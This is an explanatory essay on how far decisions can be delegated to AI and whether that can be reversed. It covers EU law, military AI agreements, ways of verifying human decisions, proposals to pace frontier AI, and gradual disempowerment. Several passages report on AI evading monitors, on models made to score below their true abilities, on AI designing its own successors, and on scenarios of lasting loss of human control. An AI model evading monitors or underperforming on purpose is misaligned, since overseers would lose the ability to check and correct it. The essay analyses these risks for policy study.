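Keeping backups with a second provider can help an organisation recover when the first one fails. In May 2024 a configuration error at Google deleted the cloud system that ran the services of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, along with the duplicate in a second location. UniSuper had kept backups with another provider, which limited the loss of data, but its members could not see their accounts for about a week.

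In Ukraine, people took over work that machines normally did. Netflix and UniSuper used one computer system to restore another, so their cases support testing replacements but offer little evidence about whether people could take over. The Ukrainian crews' work is encouraging evidence for keeping manual controls. It is weaker evidence that a bank could recover a skill it had stopped using, because closing a switch is simpler than judging 10,000 loan applications.

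### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these safeguards compulsory for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in credit assessment and employment, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or reverse their output. Those people must also be able to bring a system to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

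These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier, as the law firm Cooley reports. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the bank's lending model, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to spell out how companies can comply, according to the Data Protection Report (2026). Competition was also a factor. The Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the new law a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*).

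Article 14 protects an overseer's ability to reject a decision, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing each case and does not require the bank to employ enough people to work without the system. The Act also exempts AI used only for military purposes, where the pressure to delegate may be strongest.

Since January 2025, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, has separately required financial firms to have exit plans for outside computing services that support critical or important functions. A firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must also identify alternatives and have plans that are "sufficiently tested" (Springlex, 2022). This would cover a lending model that a bank rents, if lending counts as a critical or important function, but not one that the bank built and runs itself.

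Some firms seem to have treated the duty as paperwork. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports a warning from Copla, a compliance company, that a bank may have the right to end a contract but be unable to move the service. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) reports that early inspections led by the European Central Bank (ECB) repeatedly found plans that were too generic or untested. Copla and Orbiq both have an interest in making compliance look difficult, but the ECB itself has expressed concern about banks' reliance on a few cloud providers.

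DORA allows a firm to plan to move a service to another supplier or bring it in-house. Bringing a lending model in-house can mean running it on the bank's own computers. A bank could therefore have a thoroughly tested exit plan without employing anyone who can judge a loan.

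## Rules and agreements that bind competitors together

Spare officers and quarterly drills cost the bank money that its rivals can save. If a rule made every bank pay for them, none would fall behind by doing so. In the air defence game, a common rule can even change which choice is best.

Suppose a court could make each state compensate its neighbour for the external cost of 3. A state that delegates alone would still gain an edge worth 3 and lose 1 through its own mistakes, but it would also pay 3 in compensation, leaving it with −1 instead of 2. Its neighbour would be compensated for the external cost but would still lose 3 from being slower.

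| | B keeps control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **A delegates** | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Each state's payoff is now 1 higher if it keeps control, whatever its neighbour does, so neither has to trust the other. But liability deters delegation only if delegators pay for more than two-thirds of the harm. If victims can prove only half of it, doubling the damages in the cases they win would restore the full deterrent.

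Even full compensation can fail to prevent delegation, because it covers the harm from mistakes but leaves the edge in place. If a state's mistakes harm its neighbour by only 1, a state that delegates alone still gets 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Both states then delegate and end up at −2. To prevent this, a rule has to forbid both from delegating or remove the edge, as batch auctions would remove the advantage of trading a few microseconds faster.

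Liability is also better at preventing delegation than at reversing it. If both states have already delegated when the court opens, each gets −4, and a state that goes back alone gets −3 − *k*. It will go back alone only if *k* is below 1, although both would benefit from going back together at any *k* below 4.

### Liability and insurance

Courts can already make companies pay for some of their machines' mistakes, as Air Canada found when its chatbot misled a passenger. A revised European law on defective products explicitly covers software sold from 9 December 2026, and lets judges presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. The law covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial harm, so someone wrongly refused a loan by a lending model would need some other legal claim and would also have to suspect that the refusal was wrong.

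States rarely face a court that can make them pay. In 1996, eight years after the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting liability. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) warns that AI weapons create an accountability gap, since nobody can sensibly hold a machine responsible. This gap is a serious problem for punishing individuals but matters less for compensation, because a state could pay for the damage its forces cause whether an officer or a program made the mistake.

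Compulsory insurance could help where a company is too small to pay for the harm it might do. Insurers could also reward careful oversight before anything goes wrong by charging lower premiums for it. If an insurer charged the bank €4 million a year when its review was nominal and €1 million when its reviewers had enough time, the bank could spend up to €3 million a year on better review without losing money.

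But an insurer has to tell the two kinds of review apart, and it has few past claims to base a price on. One faulty model could also produce claims from hundreds of customers at once. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

### Licences and mandatory human decisions

A licensing authority can act before anyone is harmed. It could bar a bank from using a lending model until the bank had planted errors among the model's recommendations and shown that its officers caught them. Green wanted public agencies to provide similar evidence before using an algorithm. The licence would have to cover the bank's staffing as well as its model, and lapse if the bank later dismissed the officers.

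Lawmakers can also reserve certain decisions for people. If every lender had to use loan officers, the bank with a €7 million cost of return would avoid most of the €5 million it expected to lose to faster rivals, though its customers would still wait three days for an answer.

The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions about people that are fully automated. For years a company could argue that it complied if an employee signed off on each decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, even though the lender formally makes the final decision.

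A rule that only requires a person's approval is easy to satisfy. Since January 2025, California has required that a doctor or another qualified professional, not an algorithm, make any decision by a health insurer to refuse care as medically unnecessary. But ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals. Cigna disputed the account. A stricter law could set a minimum time per case or limit how many cases one reviewer may decide in a day. Inspectors can check compliance with either rule, but compliance doesn't show that a reviewer was paying attention.

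### What states have promised each other

A voluntary promise can be enough in an assurance game, but not in the original air defence game, where a state gains 2 by breaking it. A binding agreement works only if the expected penalty exceeds that gain. If other states detect one violation in ten, the penalty itself must be more than 20. A treaty without inspections may therefore restrain states less than a voluntary arrangement that lets each side see what the other is doing.

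In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement was political, with no inspections or penalties, and it set no limit on how much a leader may rely on AI for warning and advice, even though a false warning could leave a leader with little real choice. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such promises. They point to the Soviet Perimeter system and suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

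After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, their governments described a broader understanding. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke only of "joint guardrails", and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

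In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every shot, which would rule out the automatic mode on Phalanx. It could also mean that a commander switched that mode on an hour earlier, which would require little change from either military. The two countries have made more practical progress on accidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive welcomed a White House step towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline could help leaders explain a malfunction before the other side retaliates, if they learn of it in time.

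In the same month, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement with 128 state parties, held its review conference in Geneva. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014. At the conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

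Løvold, who supports a treaty, describes how the proposal grew weaker. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as a possible alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as one to "protocol". At about two on Saturday morning, under the draft, states would still negotiate an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

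The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and says the agreement leaves open whether future measures will be legally binding. The conference ended the day after Bessent's interview. Washington's positions are compatible, since a government can accept a loose understanding with its main rival while rejecting a treaty that might restrict its weapons. But the understanding does not look like a step towards such a treaty.

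Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, but its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave, citing the threat from Russia. They are in a similar position to a state that keeps control while its neighbour delegates, which gets −6 in the original game. A treaty without the main military powers may still set a standard, but the members most exposed to those powers have the strongest reason to leave.

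### How to check that a person decides

Suppose A and B sign a treaty requiring a person to approve every attack by an armed drone. A's inspectors examine a drone at B's base. It would have the same camera, radio, computer and warhead if it could attack without approval. The only difference may be one software setting. Inspectors can count missiles in silos, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting".

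The inspectors therefore ask to see the software. B is reluctant, because the code would also show A how the drone recognises targets and how to fool it. If B agrees anyway, the inspectors can confirm only that the drone waits for approval on the day they inspect it, because B could send every drone a new version of the software over the radio that night.

Even if B never changes the software, its operators may approve every target within a second. B has the most reason to remove the approval step during a war, when jamming cuts the radio links and the inspectors have left. A treaty that works well for years in peacetime could therefore fail within a week of war breaking out.

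In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that weapons keep sealed records of how operators approve and control each attack. A country would keep the records secret but regularly give an international body a digital fingerprint of them, a short code calculated from the data. If the country later altered a record, the record would no longer match the fingerprint. Inspectors could ask to see particular records after an incident or at random.

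Checking a small random sample of records can reveal violations when they are common. If B made 1,000 recorded attacks and 10% lacked approval, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one unapproved attack. If only 1% lacked approval, the chance would fall to about 26%. The records could also show how long each operator took, which would help expose the one-second approvals.

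But B could leave an illegal attack out of the records, or let a program press the approval button. Inspectors would need independent evidence of attacks, for example from satellites or wreckage, to discover an omission. Detecting automated approval might require proof that a living person was at the controls. And because the records may reveal tactics, B would probably release them only long after the attack, when they could support a penalty but not prevent the harm.

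Inspectors could also interview B's operators, watch exercises and count control stations to learn how its forces make decisions. If B has 20 operators who each need two minutes to assess a target, they can review at most 600 attacks an hour. If an exercise produces 3,000 an hour, the operators cannot have properly reviewed most of them. Staff and radio capacity are harder to change quickly than software. But B could train its operators to follow the rules when inspectors are present, and a small force could break the rules while launching no more attacks than its staff could have reviewed.

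Nuclear launch might be somewhat easier to check, because few people and sites are involved and every government wants to prevent an accidental launch. But no government is likely to show a rival exactly how its launch orders work. AI might help inspectors search records and satellite images. Rendall and colleagues mention such monitoring as a possible benefit of more advanced systems, but each side would have to trust the AI doing it.

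### Slowing the companies that build AI

In late November 2026, leaders of the two best-known American AI companies proposed limits on their industry. They worried partly about delegation inside their own companies, where AI could soon design its successor with little human involvement.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he said the company wanted time to improve the model's security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

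As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, so that people have time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. He would also let the government block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a system much like licensing. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

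In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how long each of these steps would delay dangerous capabilities, or two milestones on the way to them. The table gives the median estimates.

| Step | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
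| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

A six-week delay may achieve so little because Anthropic continues its other research and can start training in January with better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay and says the estimates for longer waiting periods are highly uncertain. The estimates also depend on a theory of how AI speeds up its own development, which nobody has been able to test over the full range. Still, the comparison suggests that restricting what a company does with a finished model could slow progress more than delaying training of the next one.

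In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that companies share limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safeguards and people's own abilities improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules are needed so that cautious companies do not fall behind. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped work on its strongest models, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

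Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The score is precise, and progress on it has accompanied gains in other abilities. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who first proposed using it, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between companies and leave out progress made after pretraining.

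In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer offered to collaborate but explained why perplexity alone would not be enough. Companies improve a pretrained model by reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards, and its pretraining score does not reflect those gains. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his example of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which predicted text better than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

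Kaplan also warned that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Companies could also easily make their models score worse than their true abilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so is bad at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit would be better than none. Kaplan would also measure a finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitors and how much it speeds up AI research.

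The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit how much computing power companies spend on making AI more capable. Under such a limit, companies could relabel capabilities work as safety research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore propose counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, even if this sometimes restricts harmless projects. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but it would also restrict safety work.

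Outsiders would have to check any of these limits, and competition makes companies reluctant to show them the evidence. The research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. It also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk assessors. Those evaluators may learn much more than the public, but everyone else will have to trust their judgement.

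All these steps are proposals or voluntary commitments. Amodei believes that good practices can spread without a law, in what he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. If he is right, caution gives a company some competitive advantage. But his evidence is his own experience, and a practice that affects a few hires is much easier to copy than one that delays progress by months.

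### Who gains from a common rule

A common rule can protect companies already ahead. If a licence to use a lending model costs €2 million, a bank with annual revenue of €2 billion spends 0.1% of it on the licence, while a bank with €20 million spends 10%. Small banks might give up on AI or merge with large ones. Regulators can reduce this effect by charging according to size and testing a shared model only once, though each bank would still have to show that its own staff can oversee the model.

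A ceiling on capability, by contrast, stops the leader first and lets others catch up. That could create a new problem, because in the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing was hardest to avoid when rivals were almost level. Companies just below the limit would all be well placed to break it. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may also violate competition law, so governments would probably have to make or approve the agreement.

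Rules also favour cheats if nobody can detect violations. Amodei cites this kind of risk when he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so they would lose their lead if they alone observed a long pause. Lifland draws a different conclusion from the narrow lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America could wait alone, so America should pause now and try hard to negotiate with China. If China proved determined to race, he would want America to resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

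Their dispute depends partly on how well compliance can be verified, which may be easier for training than for weapons. A country can change a drone's settings in secret, but training a leading model takes enormous data centres whose power supply and cooling are hard to hide. Training becomes harder to verify if companies find ways to do it with much less computing power, or rely more on improving existing models.

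A rule that keeps people in charge can mean losing real benefits. At the detection rates in the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists would miss about 140 more cancers per 100,000 women screened if a law required them to work without AI. Liability is more flexible than a ban in such cases. If delegation also saved each state in the air defence game 5, both would still delegate after paying the full 3 for the harm they caused, and each would end up with 1, compared with 0 if neither delegated.

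## Whether many small delegations could become permanent

A liability law or a treaty can return decisions to people only while governments still answer to people and can enforce it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) argues that enough delegation could destroy this means of reversing it too. In its account, banks, armies, ministries and broadcasters each hand over work for reasons that make sense at the time, and together they create a society that no longer needs people and that people can no longer steer. This requires no rebellion by machines, unlike the second half of Christiano's 2019 scenario.

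### Six premises

| Premise | Example | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Economies and states mostly serve people today, but nothing guarantees it | A government builds schools because voters want them | The starting point |
| People keep them that way by voting and buying, and because institutions need human work and thought | A state needs taxpayers and willing soldiers | Return |
| AI that replaces this work weakens both kinds of influence | A ministry that runs without staff has no strike to fear | Competition and return |
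| Where harmful incentives exist, AI follows them more effectively | Software keeps rents high | Competition |
| The economy, the state and culture affect one another, so failures spread | AI firms spend their profits on lobbying | Return |
| People can no longer influence outcomes or command resources | No institution is left that could restore human control | Return |

The competitive premises extend Hendrycks's selection argument from firms to whole institutions. According to the conference version of the essay, *Position* (2025), decision-makers who resist the pressure to do without people will eventually lose out to those who don't. This could take decades, since a small advantage changes a market slowly. The premises about reversing delegation are more distinctive. If they were false, a society could reverse any delegation it came to regret.

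Governments' dependence on human work has sometimes protected people when their formal rights didn't. In August 1991, Soviet troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Automated forces might not have refused. The American federal government also depends on workers for money, since individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of its revenue. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would lose much less if its citizens stopped working.

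This premise is hard to test, because every society so far has needed human work. Countries that live off oil come closest to being an exception. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic, which fits the argument. But a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and still is. But it still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so oil states show only what happens when a government needs its citizens' taxes less.

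Whether failures spread can make a large difference to the risk. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 20% chance of slipping out of human control. If the failures are independent, the probability of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If losing the economy raises the state's chance to 60%, and losing both raises culture's chance to 60%, the probability is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.2%. These numbers are invented. Links between the systems could also reduce the risk, since a state still under human control can repair an economy.

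The last premise goes well beyond hysteresis. Dixit's firm returns to human decisions once its losses are high enough, but these people have no way to return, even though they would give up almost anything to do so.

### Slow adoption and other kinds of control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change society about as slowly as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If adoption stays that slow, people will see AI systems fail many times before they depend on them.

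Kapoor and Narayanan agree that requiring a person to approve every action usually produces a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe rival. They would rely instead on audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic stops, and they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking them. They expect markets to encourage such oversight, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, for example, the cautious Waymo leads. Cruise, which took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber sold its self-driving unit.

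That seems right where failures are visible, as in a car crash, which has a time, a place and a manufacturer. Kapoor and Narayanan give social media as a case where markets and regulators did badly because nobody could easily trace the harm to a product. The harm from a lending model that wrongly refuses sound borrowers seems similarly hard to trace. Kapoor and Narayanan exclude military AI from their analysis, so they don't address the pressure on armed forces. People who monitor decisions instead of approving them also still need the skills that Bainbridge expected them to lose.

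Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. That now looks doubtful. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The result doesn't refute their exact claim, because people often give willingly, an objection Kapoor and Narayanan had already made to tests of this kind. But they had also argued that AI would be much easier to control if concerns about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, and it is now harder to rely on that being the case.

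The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Much of the disagreement about speed is over what to count. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan point to a survey in which most American doctors used AI, but only 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. That admission matters more now that AI companies are discussing how long to wait before letting a new model help build the next one.

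Slow adoption could still lead to extensive delegation. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan described in an interview a future in which chief executives could defer to AI on most of a company's big decisions. The executives would keep formal authority, but the AI would have much of the real authority. Narayanan then differs from Kulveit and colleagues mainly on whether the executives could take those decisions back. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues does not need sudden change either. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that "gradual" in this argument means gradual compared with the usual takeover scenarios.

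### Owners, voters and loyal machines

Another reply is that people keep the legal power to stop AI systems, however much work the systems do, because AI systems own nothing and cannot vote. A bank's shareholders can dismiss a board that relies too much on a lending model, and a parliament can ban the model.

Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that owning capital will not protect people for long. He compared future owners to Europe's landed aristocrats, who held most of the wealth and political power when the industrial revolution began but lost their dominance to the people who ran the new economy. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, and millions of people today receive dividends from companies they know nothing about. But shareholders' claims are enforced by courts and police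 forces staffed by people. The argument that the law will protect owners is therefore weakest if states have also delegated enforcement to AI.

Legal ownership may also protect only the owners. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on LessWrong, argues that automation moves economic power from workers to owners of capital, and military power from soldiers to whoever controls the machines. Competition between AI companies, chip makers and their customers affects which owners gain, but the gains still come at workers' expense. Most people could be disempowered even if a small group kept full control of AI.

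AI that is loyal to its users might prevent this by warning them and helping them to act together. Carl Shulman made a similar argument in reply to Christiano. In the bank example, a loyal AI system could work out that returning together would cost each bank far less than returning alone, draft an agreement, and check that the other banks kept to it. People fail to coordinate partly because bargaining and checking take a lot of work, and AI could greatly reduce that work.

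Kulveit and colleagues answer in *Position* that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. A loyal system serves its user, who may have reason to keep delegating. If the bank's managers ask whether to stop while their competitors continue, an honest system would advise against it. Landlords and petrol stations profit when rivals' software keeps prices high, so systems loyal to them would help preserve the arrangement. Tenants and drivers could use AI to organise against it, but they would need as much access to capable systems as the companies have. Alignment would still remove one obstacle to reversing delegation, because the systems themselves would not resist.

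### Opposition and further preconditions

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the strikes, campaigns and political conflicts that usually accompany new technology. He expects people to react to what they believe AI will do, possibly well before it happens. Bank customers who expect a failure can cause one by withdrawing their money, and citizens who expect to lose control may likewise change the outcome by resisting early.

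To explain why people might not notice and organise, *Position* argues that companies gaining from automation would use their money to influence policy and opinion, and that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture, making it harder for citizens to coordinate. This could happen, but it doesn't establish that resistance would fail. Dutch campaigners got rid of voting machines in 19 months, and Australians eventually ended Robodebt, though no rival gained in either case when the government gave way. Protesters in one country can change their own government's payoffs but not what its neighbour does. Jedlička's point about beliefs also applies in both directions, because managers who expect every rival to delegate will do so themselves.

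*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence over civilisation's direction and will never again have a realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI is not enough by itself. If a welfare office can't work without AI but parliament can still rewrite its rules, hire staff and accept a few bad years, people have lost fallback capacity but kept the power to rebuild it. Even if no loan officers remained in the country, the bank could train 33 new ones, because people first worked out how to judge loans without being taught. For the loss to be permanent, something must stop every later generation from rebuilding that capacity. This might be an automated police force that nobody can overrule, or an economy so dependent on AI that people would starve during the changeover.

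Kulveit and colleagues describe rules that limit AI's influence as "stopgaps", because the pressure to remove them would continue. That is a fair warning, but a rule that lasted 20 years would still give people that long to find something better.

### When lasting delegation could be good

A person with a pacemaker doesn't choose when it acts, but it gives her more control over her life. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that humanity might keep control of what it cares about even without direct control over AI systems. If AI judges loans or diagnoses cancer better than humans ever will, insisting on a human decision would make people worse off for the sake of a principle.

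Lasting delegation can also make promises believable. Politicians are tempted to cut interest rates before elections, and people know this, so many governments gave control of rates to independent central banks. Parliament could end the Bank of England's independence by repealing an ordinary law. The European Central Bank's independence is more credible because it rests on a treaty that all 27 member states would have to agree to change.

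AI might extend this to rivals who would not trust any human arbitrator. In the air defence game, A and B could agree to keep officers in charge and let a jointly inspected AI system control the switch to automatic firing. Each would get 0, provided neither could change the system alone. The agreement doesn't have to be permanent, as long as leaving it is slow. If either state must give a year's notice, B has time to prepare its own automatic defences after A announces its exit. A then goes from 0 to −4 without first gaining the 2 it would have got by surprise. If the shared system proves faulty, both can agree to replace it much sooner.

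Making delegation permanent gives up the option of dropping a bad system, which has value even when delegation is probably beneficial. Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of doing better than people by 1 unit a year and a 10% chance of doing worse by 5 units. Permanent delegation is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 units a year on average, so it beats having no AI. If people could quickly recognise a bad system and easily drop it, delegation would be worth almost 0.9. Permanence is therefore worthwhile only if the added credibility brings more than the roughly 0.5 units a year it gives up.

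Before accepting a permanent delegation, people would therefore need evidence that the system does better in rare and novel cases as well as routine ones. They would also need to know how it responds when human values change, who bears the consequences of its mistakes, and whether they could detect a decline without asking the system itself. A five-year trial could provide some of this evidence for lending, because people can check whether loans are repaid. It would provide much less for a system meant to run a nuclear treaty for a century, because such a treaty may face its hardest test only once.

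### How long early choices can last

The claim that delegation could be irreversible is part of a wider dispute about lock-in, a state in which values or institutions persist because nobody can change them. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of China, where several schools of thought competed for centuries before the Han dynasty adopted Confucianism as official doctrine. Confucianism then shaped the training of officials, with interruptions, until the early twentieth century. MacAskill worries that advanced AI could allow the values dominant at the time of its arrival to last much longer.

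*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, concludes that it is technically possible for an AI-run institution to pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, provided that its AI is aligned with those goals and no outside power can defeat it. Institutions usually decay because their founders die, successors reinterpret the founders' wishes, and rebels or foreign enemies overthrow the institution. Software can make exact copies of itself, compare them and repair any that differ. Suppose an institution stores its goals on 11 computers, each with a 1% chance of corruption in a year, and restores them every year by majority vote. If the faults are independent, most of the copies will be corrupted in the same year less than once in two billion years, on average.

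The argument depends mostly on the two conditions. An institution with a 1% chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting 69 years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to cut the annual risk to less than one in a million. Perfect copies remove only one source of that risk. A shared software fault could corrupt all 11 copies at once, and a well-preserved goal can still fail when circumstances change. There is no historical precedent for anything like this, and Confucianism survived while a very large number of other doctrines disappeared.

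Economists also disagree about how much distant history shapes the present. Many studies find that institutions predict wealth or trust centuries later. Morgan Kelly re-examined 27 of them in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) and found that many of the results could be illusions, because neighbouring places tend to resemble one another and so two unrelated maps can seem closely linked. In most of the studies, random patterns on a map often explained the modern data better than the historical cause did.

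A choice about delegation can matter even if it lasts far less than a million years. Under the American constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. The rule has lasted since 1789 because the states that benefit can block its removal, even though California now has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming. MacAskill's later essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) makes a more modest claim than total lock-in. It lists several possible events this century that could have lasting effects, including the creation of institutions enforced by AI and a global concentration of power. MacAskill isn't very confident that these events will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth influencing. By that reasoning, the first treaty or constitution to give AI lasting authority deserves much more caution than a bank's choice of lending model, even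 if both seem equally easy to adopt.

### What would favour each side

| Measurement over several years | Favours continued human control | Favours lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that people catch and overturn | Stays level or rises | Falls towards zero |
| Time needed to restore manual operation in unannounced drills | Stays at days or weeks | Grows from one drill to the next |
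| Share of serious failures followed by withdrawal | Stays level, even where rivals compete | Falls, even where harm is proven |
| Market share of firms with strict oversight | Holds steady | Shrinks wherever AI spreads |
| Governments' response to voters as taxes on work decline | Unchanged | Weakens |

Each measurement can mislead. Withdrawals may become rarer because systems fail less often, so researchers should count them as a share of serious failures. If 20 serious failures lead to 10 withdrawals in one period and 8 lead to 2 in the next, the rate has dropped from a half to a quarter. Even that drop could mean companies have learned to repair systems without withdrawing them. A longer restoration time is worrying only if people might need to do the work themselves again, and few people think they will need to go back to hand calculation.

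An AI system's official title is a poor guide to how much it decides. *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, a post by one of the essay's co-authors, reports that Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella as a government minister. A ministry where officials sign whatever an unnamed program recommends could have delegated far more to AI than Albania has to Diella.

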